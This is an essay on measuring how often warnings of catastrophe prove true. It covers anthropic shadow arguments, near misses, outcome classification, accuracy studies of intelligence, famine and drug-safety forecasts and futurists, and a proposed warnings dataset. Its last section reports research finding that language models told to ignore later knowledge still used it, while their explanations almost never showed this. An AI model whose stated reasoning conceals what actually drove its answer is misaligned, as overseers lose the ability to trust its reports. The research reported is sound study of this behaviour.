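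Their example is an enormous volcanic eruption with a 50% chance of happening in a given period, which humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Eruptions happen on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those, as well as on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of inhabited planets with a catastrophe in their past is:

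PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

This share approaches zero as Q does, whatever the value of P, unless the catastrophe was certain. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing from history about the chance of events that would certainly kill everyone. They think the bias affects estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares, to the extent that those estimates rely on records found on Earth. For example, nobody could find the crater of a 100 km asteroid that hit Earth in the past million years, but astronomers can look for such asteroids directly.

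In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom similarly warn against inferring from nearly four billion years of life on Earth that cosmic disasters must be rare. They try to avoid the problem by using the times when habitable planets form to calculate a limit on how often such disasters occur.

### Does survival count as evidence?

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that a survivor's record tends to contain too few eruptions. But he argues that survival is also evidence. Long survival is more likely if eruptions are rare, so it should lower the estimate of their frequency. This cancels the upward correction that Ćirković and colleagues recommend, so people can use the observed frequency, provided the record is long enough.

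To put numbers on his argument, suppose a survivor thinks the chance of an eruption was equally likely to have been 50% or 5%, and would again have had a 10% chance of surviving one. The record shows no eruption.

| What the survivor takes into account | Probability of the 50% theory |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Only that people survived | 37% |
| That people survived, and that there was no eruption | 34% |
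| Only how rare eruptions are in survivors' records, ignoring the survival itself | 48% |

An observer on Mars, who would have been safe whether or not Earth had an eruption, would also get 34% after seeing none. The survivor gets a different answer only by leaving out part of the evidence.

Teruji Thomas makes the same point with the example of a dog that sometimes barks when its owner tosses heads. Once the owner knows how many heads there were, the dog's silence is no further evidence about whether the coin is biased. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* argues similarly that the risk of catastrophe affects our existence only by affecting which catastrophes happen, so once we know which ones happened, our existence is no further evidence about the risk.

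The general model in *Anthropic Shadow* seems to support this reply. In it, α is the chance of a disaster on each of N occasions, and β is the chance that a disaster kills everyone. The probability that people survive and find k disasters in their past is:

(number of ways to choose k occasions from N) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k

The last factor is the chance of surviving all k disasters. It does not contain α, so it does not affect which value of α fits the record best. That value is k ÷ N, the observed frequency, as it would be for a coin.

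The disagreement is about whether people should treat their own existence as ordinary evidence. The usual analogy for the anthropic shadow is a fishing net with six-inch holes, which catches no small fish whether or not the pond contains any. Teruji Thomas replies that the reason for the large holes matters. If somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. He thinks our existence is like the net designed for its pond, because people are more likely to exist this late in Earth's history if deadly eruptions are rare.

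Some philosophers reject this. The self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning about one's own existence, favours theories on which more observers exist, and so theories on which catastrophes are rare. Turchin's *A Pin and a Balloon* disputes the claim that this rule cancels the anthropic shadow. But Teruji Thomas's argument needs no unusual rule if a survivor may reason about eruptions as the observer on Mars does, and it is hard to see why the two should disagree when they have seen the same events.

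If he is right, people should treat years without extinction like any other harmless steps. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that nuclear weapons have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each year and that they have no chance of doing so. After eighty years of survival, that person should lower the probability of the first theory from 50% to about 31%. If the first theory put the risk at 0.1% a year instead, its probability would fall only to 48%. Humanity's much longer survival before 1945 does not help decide between the theories, because nuclear weapons did not exist then. The same is true of survival before any other new hazard appeared.

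### Near misses

Near misses might provide better evidence about extinction, since people survive to count them. The yearly risk depends on how many near misses to expect and how likely each is to end in disaster. Researchers can estimate the number of near misses from records, but not the chance that one ends in disaster, and surviving a near miss changes both estimates.

Suppose historians find 20 incidents that could have started a nuclear war. If each had a 50% chance of doing so, the chance of avoiding war in all 20 would be about one in a million. It would be 12% if each had a 10% chance of starting a war, and 82% if each had a 1% chance. A long list of near misses is evidence that dangerous situations are common and that each one was less dangerous than it seemed. People who cite only the number of incidents, or only the fact that none led to war, leave out part of the evidence.

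Near misses are most informative when somebody can measure how close they came to disaster, as with the blackened grease behind the space shuttle's O-rings. It is much harder to measure how close an official came to ordering a missile launch. Historians need to decide what counts as a near miss before they search the archives, so that they do not collect only the frightening incidents.

### A scheme for classifying outcomes

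The scheme below tests each warning against the harm, scale and time that the warner stated or clearly implied. Someone who made several claims gets a separate entry for each, which can change a count considerably.

| Question, in this order | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Could any outcome count against the warning? | **Untestable**: a drug will be fatal at some dose, with no limit given | Go to the next question |
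| Did the harm come, on the stated scale and in time? | Go to the next question | **Vindicated**: machines will put textile workers out of work |
| Has the time run out? | **Unresolved**: a harm predicted for a date still to come | Go to the next question |
| Is there evidence that preventive action may explain the absence of harm? | **False alarm**: Ehrlich's famines of the 1970s | **Heeded**: costly Y2K failures in large organisations without repairs |

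Each label should have two notes. The first records the probability the warner stated, because a harm given a 2% chance will usually not happen even if the estimate was right. The second records whether the warner identified the correct cause and whether the people affected regarded the result as a harm. A warning of human extinction can receive any label except "vindicated", so the lack of vindicated cases is not, by itself, evidence that these warners are less reliable than others.

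## What did studies find when they counted every warning?

Some organisations routinely issue warnings and keep a record of them, so researchers can check every warning, including the forgotten ones. The most thorough studies of this kind cover intelligence reports, food crises and the side effects of medicines. Studies of long-range technology forecasts have to rely on books and lists instead.

### Intelligence forecasts

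Intelligence agencies seldom measure the accuracy of their forecasts, because few analysts state numerical probabilities and few agencies track what happened. One Canadian unit included numerical probabilities in the internal versions of its reports, but not in the finished ones. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) used the internal versions to grade 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat between March 2005 and December 2011. They took every judgment in the reports and removed those they could not score.

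| Stage | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| Every judgment in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts that did not depend on an "if" | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Final set, without team forecasts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

Two experts from outside the division decided which events had happened. Each graded a different set of forecasts, apart from 50 that both graded, and they agreed on 90% of those.

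If a probability above 50% counts as a yes and anything else as a no, the analysts were right 94% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes break down like this:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not. Calibration error is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

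The uncertainty figure equals the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so a value of 0.240 means that either 40% or 60% of the events happened. About 90 forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Even if all 90 were false alarms, roughly 87% of the events that the analysts considered more likely than not did happen. A predictive value that high is much easier to reach when about half of the events happen than when one in a hundred does.

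The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their forecasts matched events better when Mandel and Barnes changed every 75% to 90% and every 10% to zero. The analysts were more underconfident on difficult subjects and on those that mattered most to policy makers. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to a professional habit of caution, but caution can also make a remote danger look larger than it is. For example, one forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months, but judging by the unit's record, a 10% forecast was better read as close to zero.

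These analysts did far better than the political experts in Tetlock's first large study. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for his best forecasters. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts took more care because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. Or their questions may have been easier. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 were clear enough to grade. It found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason for the analysts' success, and the reports' key judgments were just as accurate as their other forecasts.

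The exclusions probably did not distort the result much either. When Mandel and Barnes put back the forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and scored them as partly right, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. It was 0.097 when they put back the forecasts that used words such as "might" and treated each as 50%.

The study's main weakness as evidence about warnings is that it does not separate warnings from other forecasts. Many of the events were not harms, and the analysts sometimes predicted that nothing would change. In one case, they gave a 90% chance that distrust would stop two parties from forming a stronger alliance. The study also leaves out the 15% of judgments that took the form "if X happens, Y is likely", which is how people often phrase a warning. And it does not compare the analysts with a simple rule, such as always predicting no change.

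### Food crises

Researchers have compared warnings with outcomes for food crises. The US aid agency USAID set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985, after famines in East and West Africa. FEWS NET rates the food supply in each area it covers from 1 (minimal problems) through 2 (stressed), 3 (crisis) and 4 (emergency) to 5 (famine). Several times a year it publishes a rating for the present and projections for the coming months. Every projection is on file, so researchers don't have to search for warnings and can check each one against the rating FEWS NET later gave.

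Bertetti and colleagues (2024), in *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network*, counted every warning for 24 African countries and Yemen, using reports from 2016 onwards. They also tested three simple rules that require no knowledge of weather, prices or war.

| Method | Share of ratings it got right |
|---|---|
| FEWS NET's projection | 78% |
| Assume no change since the last report | 76% |
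| Repeat the worse of the last two ratings | 74% |
| Repeat the rating from the same season last year | 67% |

FEWS NET beat the no-change rule by only two percentage points, because food supplies in most places stay about the same from one report to the next. In Uganda, which is usually food-secure, FEWS NET was right about 92% of the time. In Somalia and South Sudan, where warnings matter most, it was right 57% and 60% of the time. Sudden violence explains most of the errors in South Sudan. Errors were usually small, and only 1.3% of projections were off by two or more levels.

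Overall accuracy is a poor measure of warnings, though. The no-change rule is 76% accurate, but it can never predict a new crisis, so its hit rate for new crises is zero. *Fine-grained prediction of food insecurity using news streams* (2021) measured how well forecasts predicted outbreaks, defined as an area moving from level 2 or below to level 3 or above and staying there for at least two periods. FEWS NET's experts had a hit rate of 66% and a predictive value of 70%. For every 100 outbreaks, they would have missed 34 and given about 28 false alarms. A statistical model in the same paper had a hit rate of 86% and a predictive value of 80%.

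Predictions of the worst outcomes have been less reliable. *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) checked projections for 25 countries between 2009 and 2020. It found that 84% were right overall, but that accuracy fell sharply as conditions worsened and that the errors leaned towards predicting too much hunger. *Five levels of famine prevention* (Howe, Fitzpatrick and Maxwell, 2024) put accuracy for famine at only 29%.

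These figures may overstate how much worse FEWS NET is at predicting famine than at predicting ordinary conditions. A famine warning is supposed to bring food aid, and Howe and colleagues suggest that aid may have prevented some of the predicted famines. Hope Michelson, who has studied similar ratings, similarly told UC Santa Barbara's news service that if the ratings are correct and effective, "they're always wrong". If aid did prevent a predicted famine, counting that heeded warning as a false alarm makes the predictive value too low.

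Nobody knows how many of the mistaken projections aid can explain. Backer and Billing found that accuracy seemed to vary with the humanitarian response, but also with climate and conflict. Some errors clearly had other causes, as in the summer of 2020, when FEWS NET overestimated how quickly Covid-19 would cause hunger and predicted emergencies that did not occur in parts of Yemen and Sudan. Forecasters may also deliberately lean towards the worse outcome. Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues (2026), in *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action*, compared FEWS NET in Somalia with a separate system run by 16 organisations, and found that both usually erred by predicting too much hunger. They consider this precaution appropriate in humanitarian work, as long as the people who spend the money know about it. Their institute, HeiGIT, reports that FEWS NET's projections matched later ratings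 61.8% of the time and the other system's 64.5%.

Somalia also had a vindicated warning that might belong in Clarke and Eddy's book. According to an earlier study that Seyffer and colleagues summarise, FEWS NET gave timely and accurate warnings before the 2011 famine, but decision makers did not act on them. Howe and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 258,000 deaths. A complete record includes this case along with the crises that FEWS NET missed and the predicted emergencies that did not happen.

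The main weakness of all these studies is that FEWS NET graded its own projections. Analysts who predicted an emergency may later see one in ambiguous data. If the same faulty information affects both the projection and the later rating, the two can agree and both be wrong. Bertetti and colleagues considered checking the projections against outside measures, such as surveys of what households eat, but each covers only part of the problem.

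### Drug safety and regulation

A drug safety signal is an early indication that a medicine may cause a particular harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for signals in a database of reports about patients who became ill while taking a medicine, and publishes the ones it decides to investigate. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022) examined all 603 signals that the FDA published from this database between 2008 and 2019.

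By December 2021, the FDA had reached a decision on 413 of the 603 signals. It took action on 322 (78%), nearly always by changing the drug's label, and took no action on the other 91. The remaining 190 were unresolved, so the share of all 603 that eventually lead to action could be anywhere from 53% to 85%.

This share measures how often the FDA thought a response was justified, not how often the drug caused the harm. Changing a label is a mild step, and the law allows it when there is reasonable evidence that the drug is responsible. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* explains that there is no generally accepted standard for deciding whether a signal was true or false.

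Dhodapkar and colleagues therefore looked for independent support. They took the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015, of which the FDA had resolved 76, and found relevant publications on 57. For 17 of those 57, or 30%, at least one published study supported the FDA's action. Schneider (2022) explains in *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions* that the study had to find a statistically significant link in the same direction, and that descriptions of individual patients did not count. The FDA's own Sentinel Initiative, which monitors medicines after they go on sale, had assessed four of the signals and supported the FDA's action on none of them.

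The other 40 signals were not necessarily false. Some side effects are so rare that nobody is likely to study them well enough to find a link, and the FDA has trial data and case details that it does not publish. Joseph Ross, the study's senior author, told Schneider that the FDA might have used other evidence but had documented none. The true predictive value could therefore be well above 30%, but the study cannot show whether it is close to 78%.

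The share of warnings that prove true also depends on when the count begins. The FDA screened its signals before publishing them. In a European pilot project, researchers searched the records of British family doctors by computer and got about 500 statistical signals. They dismissed more than 400 at the first check, according to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*. If each of the 500 counts as a warning, the predictive value is below 20% even if every signal that passed the check was true. Neither count includes side effects that produced no signal, so neither can be used to calculate a hit rate.

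In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases in environmental and health policy that earlier publications had called false alarms. They agreed that only four were false alarms, meaning that a government had acted against a danger that turned out not to justify action: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Most of the others were real risks, were still in dispute or had never led to regulation. The four cases are about 5% of the accusations reviewed, which is not the same as the share of warnings that prove false. The sample leaves out warnings that everyone accepts were correct, as well as false alarms that nobody wrote about. Hansen and Tickner also counted only alarms that led to regulation, so a mistaken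 warning that governments ignored could not be among the four. The review is good evidence that critics of regulation often misuse the term "false alarm", but the share of all warnings that prove false could be higher or lower than 5%.

### Long-range technology forecasts

Forecasts about technology decades ahead rarely come from an organisation that keeps records. The nearest thing to a complete set is a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute described in *The Year 2000* (1967) as very likely before the end of the century. Most were not harms, so the list tests technology forecasting in general rather than warnings.

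In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the list for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, using grades that Richard Albright had published in 2002. Albright had asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 3 meaning that the innovation had not happened yet. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining.

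The experts often disagreed, especially about vague forecasts such as new techniques for keeping fit. Averaging their scores hides some of this disagreement. If four experts gave a forecast a 1 and the other four gave it a 3, it would count as accurate even though half the panel thought it had not come true.

Muehlhauser doubts that anyone can judge how good 45% is, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same innovations were. Correctly forecasting half of a list of inventions would be impressive only if the inventions were surprising.

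Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence is easier to show. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, which is ambiguous, but they also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds between one to five and five to one. Five to one is a probability of 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave the forecasts on the first list a higher chance than that. If they gave each of the 100 forecasts a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each one 50%.

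### Why reviewers of futurists disagree

The software engineer Dan Luu reached a harsher verdict in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), judging every futurist in his sample to have a poor record. To avoid choosing people whose records he already knew, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and took those whose predictions were old enough to check. He scored Ray Kurzweil at 7% accuracy, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and Patrick Dixon at 10%. Others had made too few checkable predictions for a percentage, or predictions too vague to grade.

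Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had taken a more favorable view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He relied on the consultancy Arb Research's grades for predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky was answering the objection that past futurists did so badly that long-range forecasting is pointless. Luu wanted to know which methods had worked so that he could judge present-day predictions that use them. A record can be good enough to answer the objection Karnofsky addressed and still be too poor for Luu's purpose.

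They also looked at different people. Neither sample represents everyone who has made predictions about technology, because both included only famous people. Using Wikipedia's list kept Luu's own opinions of the futurists from affecting whom he included, but people can get onto such a list by making bold predictions. Denrell and Fang's results suggest that a group chosen this way would be less accurate than forecasters in general.

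Graders also differ in how strict they are. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that 115 of 147 predictions by Kurzweil were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", an accuracy of 86%. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, using the version from when Diamandis wrote, and got 7%. The two figures may not cover the same predictions, because the count of 147 comes from Kurzweil's own 2010 review of his predictions for 2009. But Kurzweil was grading himself, and the gap is so wide that part of it probably comes from how strictly he and Luu read the predictions and the facts.

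Luu thinks Kurzweil went wrong mainly by assuming that growth in almost every field would be exponential and keep accelerating. He also says Kurzweil and other futurists round up the evidence to fit their ideas. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu puts the actual annual increase at 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. He finds the same habit among some longtermists, who try to improve the distant future. A grader who rounds up will count as a success a near miss that a strict grader would count as a failure. For example, a strict grader can fail a whole prediction about a new product, its price and when it becomes common because the date was wrong.

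A forecaster's score also depends on how difficult the predictions were, since anyone can score well by predicting near-certainties. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but says that Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against people who had made bad ones. The programmer Steve Yegge gets 50%. Luu concludes that good forecasters know their subject deeply and learn from their mistakes. He picked Caplan and Yegge from memory because they had decent records, and admits that this may have biased the comparison. His conclusion therefore rests partly on forecasters chosen for their success, although he notes that Tetlock found much the same with very different data.

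### Can a figure from one field apply to another?

The table brings together the figures that come closest to a predictive value.

| Forecasts or warnings | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Events that Canadian analysts rated above 50% | An outside expert judged that the event had happened | At least about 87% |
| Resolved FDA drug signals | The FDA took action | 78% |
| FEWS NET's predictions of new food crises | FEWS NET later reported the crisis | 70% |
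| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | A panel's average rating was 2 or better | 45% |
| Resolved drug signals with relevant publications | A published study supported the FDA's response | 30% |
| Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia's list | Luu judged the prediction correct | 7% |

The two rows about drugs come from the same study, and the gap between them is larger than the gap between the intelligence analysts and FEWS NET. Anyone who quotes one of these figures therefore has to say what counted as success.

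Even with identical definitions, equally skilled forecasters would get different results in different fields, because predictive value depends on the base rate. Suppose new food crises begin in 5% of cases. FEWS NET's hit rate of 66% and predictive value of 70% would then imply a false alarm rate of about 1.5%. If forecasters with the same hit rate and false alarm rate worked in a field where the harm was ten times rarer, only 18% of their warnings would come true, by Bayes' rule.

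The forecasters also worked in different circumstances. FEWS NET's analysts look at the same places several times a year, soon learn whether they were right and can consult data on prices, rainfall and harvests. The Canadian analysts forecast no more than about a year ahead and had managers who checked their work. Kahn and Wiener wrote about inventions up to 33 years away and could not learn from their mistakes in time to correct the list.

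A sceptic who applies Kurzweil's 7% to a warning about a new technology assumes that the warner reasons as Kurzweil did and that a grader would be as strict as Luu. Someone who applies the Canadian analysts' 87% assumes that the warner has similar evidence and oversight, and that the harm is about as common as the events in those reports. Either set of assumptions might be reasonable in a particular case, but it needs evidence about the warner and the technology. The base rate of harm is usually the hardest to establish, because a new technology has little or no history of accidents to count.

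## What does a fair comparison of warnings require?

Intelligence units and famine forecasters keep files of their own warnings, but nobody keeps such a file for warnings about new technologies. A researcher who wanted to know how often those come true would have to build the record, in roughly these steps:

1. Define a warning precisely enough that two people reading the same newspaper would pick out the same ones.
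2. Choose sources from the time, such as every issue of certain newspapers and technical journals in certain years, and collect all the warnings in them or a random sample.
3. Record the harm, severity and deadline that each warner stated or implied.
4. Group repeated warnings about the same hazard.
5. Ask people who do not know the outcomes to rate how plausible each warning was.
6. Classify the outcomes, keeping heeded and unresolved warnings separate from the rest.
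7. Publish all these rules before counting anything.

### Finding the warnings

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that once anyone could buy the drug in shops, people might take too little of it and make microbes resistant. He named a harm and its cause, but he gave no date, and the harm depended on a condition. Defining a warning as something with a date would exclude his, but counting every statement that something "might" happen would include thousands of casual remarks. A possible compromise is to require a named harm, a stated cause and a claim that people should do something about the harm.

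The definition also has to suit the question. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner found that critics of regulation wrote about "eco-myths" and "unfounded health scares", often without giving their criteria. In their own review, they counted only alarms that had led to regulation. They used the definition proposed in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which required later evidence to give at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism did not qualify because no regulator acted on it, but a study of warnings would have to count it as false.

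Hansen and Tickner found their cases by searching for terms such as "health scares", "over-regulation" and "false alarms", and most came from four critics' publications. Their list therefore consists of alleged false alarms rather than a representative sample of warnings. The European Environment Agency had earlier made the opposite selection in the first volume of its *Late lessons from early warnings*, which contained only cases in which governments had failed to act on a warning. According to Hansen and Tickner, the editors invited industry to submit examples of needless precautions, but no suitable ones emerged.

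Sources from the time avoid both problems, because an editor in 1925 could not choose warnings by how they would turn out. But editors and readers still prefer some warnings to others. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did. A researcher who collected warnings through a web search would therefore get too many confident ones from non-scientists. Adding technical journals and official hearings to the newspapers would help, as would reporting the results separately for each kind of source.

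### Severity, deadlines and repeated warnings

In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation and that air power would do more than any other force to destroy it. Bombers did devastate London, Dresden and Tokyo. But Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay on failed predictions of technological doom, estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the 17th century. Whether Baldwin counts as vindicated therefore depends on whether a coder records his warning as "bombing" or "the end of civilisation". Recording these as two warnings, each with its own severity, would show that he was right about the bombing but wrong about its outcome.

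Acid rain is harder to classify. Hansen and Tickner checked the claims of critics, some of whom had said that it posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. A US government assessment in 1996 found no known damage to most forest ecosystems but did find damage to some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east. Hansen and Tickner therefore classed acid rain as a real risk. These findings vindicate a warning that sensitive forests would be damaged, but not a warning that most American forests would die. Emission controls may be part of the reason that most did not.

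Palladium includes toxic pollution among the apocalypses that never happened. The essay credits industry with solving the problem, but notes that most wealthy countries required factories to clean up in the 1970s. It also mentions that other substances have replaced chlorofluorocarbons, which were damaging the ozone layer. Warnings that led to such changes belong in the heeded class.

Coders also need a rule for deadlines. If a warner gave no date, they can allow a standard period, say 30 years, and then check whether using 15 or 50 years changes the result. They have to apply the same rule whether the harm occurred late or never occurred, or they will be tempted to extend the deadline for warners they admire.

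Repeated warnings can change the count more than any of these choices. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 statements, six of them by Elon Musk. Another version, which allows one prediction per person, lists 29. Both lists contain only failed predictions, and counting every statement instead of one per person makes the total about 50% larger.

How warnings should be counted depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to believe a particular forecaster needs to count every statement, including each new date the forecaster gave after an old one had passed. Someone asking how often a feared hazard proves real should count each hazard once, however many newspapers reported it, because otherwise one widely repeated mistake can outweigh a dozen obscure warnings that came true.

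### Sixty warnings and four answers

Suppose a researcher has followed these rules and collected 60 warnings. Twelve were vindicated, 24 were false alarms, nine were heeded and 15 are unresolved. The share that came true depends on how the researcher treats the heeded and unresolved warnings.

| Treatment | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the vindicated warnings by all 60 | 12 ÷ 60 | 20% |
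| Leave out the unresolved warnings and count the heeded ones as not vindicated | 12 ÷ (12 + 24 + 9) = 12 ÷ 45 | 27% |
| Leave out both the unresolved and the heeded warnings | 12 ÷ (12 + 24) = 12 ÷ 36 | 33% |
| Leave out the unresolved warnings and count the heeded ones as true | (12 + 9) ÷ 45 = 21 ÷ 45 | 47% |

All four calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. The 20% figure comes from counting unresolved warnings as failures, which is unfair to recent warners. The 27% figure comes from counting every heeded warning as mistaken, which penalises warners for being persuasive. The 47% figure comes from counting every heeded warning as correct, on the assumption that every precaution was necessary. Leaving out both unresolved and heeded warnings gives 33%, on the assumption that the heeded warnings would have come true at the same rate as the others. People probably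 act more often on well-supported warnings, in which case the true share is higher than 33%.

Independent evidence about the heeded warnings can narrow the range. If tests of unrepaired systems, or the experience of places that took no precautions, suggested that six of the nine harms would have occurred, the share would be (12 + 6) ÷ 45, or 40%. A researcher has to wait to learn whether the unresolved warnings were true, but can calculate the lowest and highest possible shares in the meantime. The share would be 12 ÷ 60, or 20%, if none of the heeded or unresolved warnings were true, and (12 + 9 + 15) ÷ 60, or 60%, if all of them were.

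Leaving out unresolved warnings can also distort the result, because warnings with short deadlines are resolved first. If short-term warnings are more accurate, the resolved ones will make warnings in general seem more accurate than they are. A researcher can avoid this by including only years whose warnings have all passed their deadlines, though this leaves fewer recent cases.

Grouping affects this rate too. If ten of the 24 false alarms were the same prediction repeated, counting it once would leave 15 false alarms and raise the rate from 33% to 44% (12 ÷ 27). With only 36 warnings, a 95% confidence interval around the 33% would run from about 20% to 50%, even if they were a random sample.

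A researcher who chose the method after seeing these figures could report 20% to please a sceptic or 47% to please a worried reader, without making an arithmetical mistake. So researchers have to publish the rules before they start counting. Ideally, sceptics and worried people would write the rules together, so that neither side could dismiss an unwelcome result by objecting to the method.

### A proposal for a dataset

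A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*, called for something like this study. Its author was tired of hearing that people always panic about new technology and are nearly always wrong. The author had asked several people who work on AI safety for a list of past predictions of technological doom but had not obtained one. The post suggested spending up to $20,000 on researchers to produce a spreadsheet within about two months.

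The author wanted the spreadsheet to record whether the people who gave a warning were also building the technology, and whether the claim could have withstood scrutiny at the time. Both are reasonable to measure, as long as the researchers also measure them for false alarms.

A commenter proposed adding a false alarm to the list, the fear that tiny self-copying machines, or "grey goo", would consume everything around them. The commenter recalled that around 2005 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had expected molecular nanotechnology within ten years and wanted a single international body to control it. Development stalled because the physics and engineering were too difficult. The builder question is hard to code in this case because K. Eric Drexler, who popularised both the technology and the fear, had worked out designs on paper, but nobody had built the machines. Researchers would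 have to decide whether a theorist counts as a builder before checking how the theorist's warnings turned out.

No dataset of this kind seems to have appeared since. The online catalogue Boys Who Cried AI lists 37 dated forecasts about AI, the earliest from 1958, but it includes only forecasts that have proved wrong or are still open.

An earlier attempt, AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), may be the closest in method. The research group looked for people who had tried to prevent a severe problem at least ten years ahead, with little feedback on whether their efforts were working. It found 20 leads by searching the internet, asking friends and offering a bounty. One researcher then spent about half an hour on each case and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, such as the novelty of the threat and the amount of feedback available. Fleming's warning about antibiotics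 scored among the highest, and the researcher also scored Y2K and Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*.

AI Impacts called the survey's ratings highly subjective, and the researcher's high estimates for each case were on average 80% above the low ones. The researcher also knew the outcomes of many of the cases. The survey is still useful for judging the budget. If two coders each spent four hours on each of 60 warnings, the work would take 480 hours, and $20,000 would pay them about $42 an hour. That would leave nothing for finding the warnings in old newspapers, which might well take longer than rating them.

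### Rating plausibility without knowing the outcome

The plausibility ratings let researchers ask whether a careful person could have told the true warnings from the false ones. Suppose coders rated 15 of the 36 resolved warnings as plausible, and nine of those came true. Of the other 21, three came true. The predictive value would be 60% for plausible warnings and 14% for implausible ones, so the overall average of 33% would describe neither group well.

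Coders who know the outcomes could produce this pattern just by finding the vindicated warnings more convincing. When the European Environment Agency prepared its first collection of ignored warnings, it asked the authors to judge cases by the "spirit of the times" rather than with hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Fischhoff's experiments suggest that asking is not enough. Researchers can remove names, places and dates from obscure warnings, but any coder would still recognise Challenger or Y2K.

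Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, might help. Their training data ends at a date called the cut-off. A model whose cut-off came before a disaster could process a warning about it without having been trained on accounts of the outcome.

Asking a current model to forget doesn't work. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told the models to use only what was known before 2023. Some questions had been resolved before the models' cut-offs and others afterwards. If the models had obeyed, they should have done about equally well on both sets. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in their Brier scores. It worked best for business questions and worst for politics and geopolitics, where it closed only a third of the gap, perhaps because news about elections and wars is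 plentiful.

The earlier questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, all resolved in late 2024. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's ended around the end of the year. GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek 0.136, where lower is better. DeepSeek did slightly worse on questions whose answers neither model could have known, so question difficulty cannot explain its advantage on the late-2024 questions.

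Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem either. More than 98% of the explanations didn't mention later events, yet the forecasts were too good. The models trained specially for reasoning mentioned later events slightly less often but had larger gaps. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes the failure of such instructions to the models' inability to date their own knowledge reliably.

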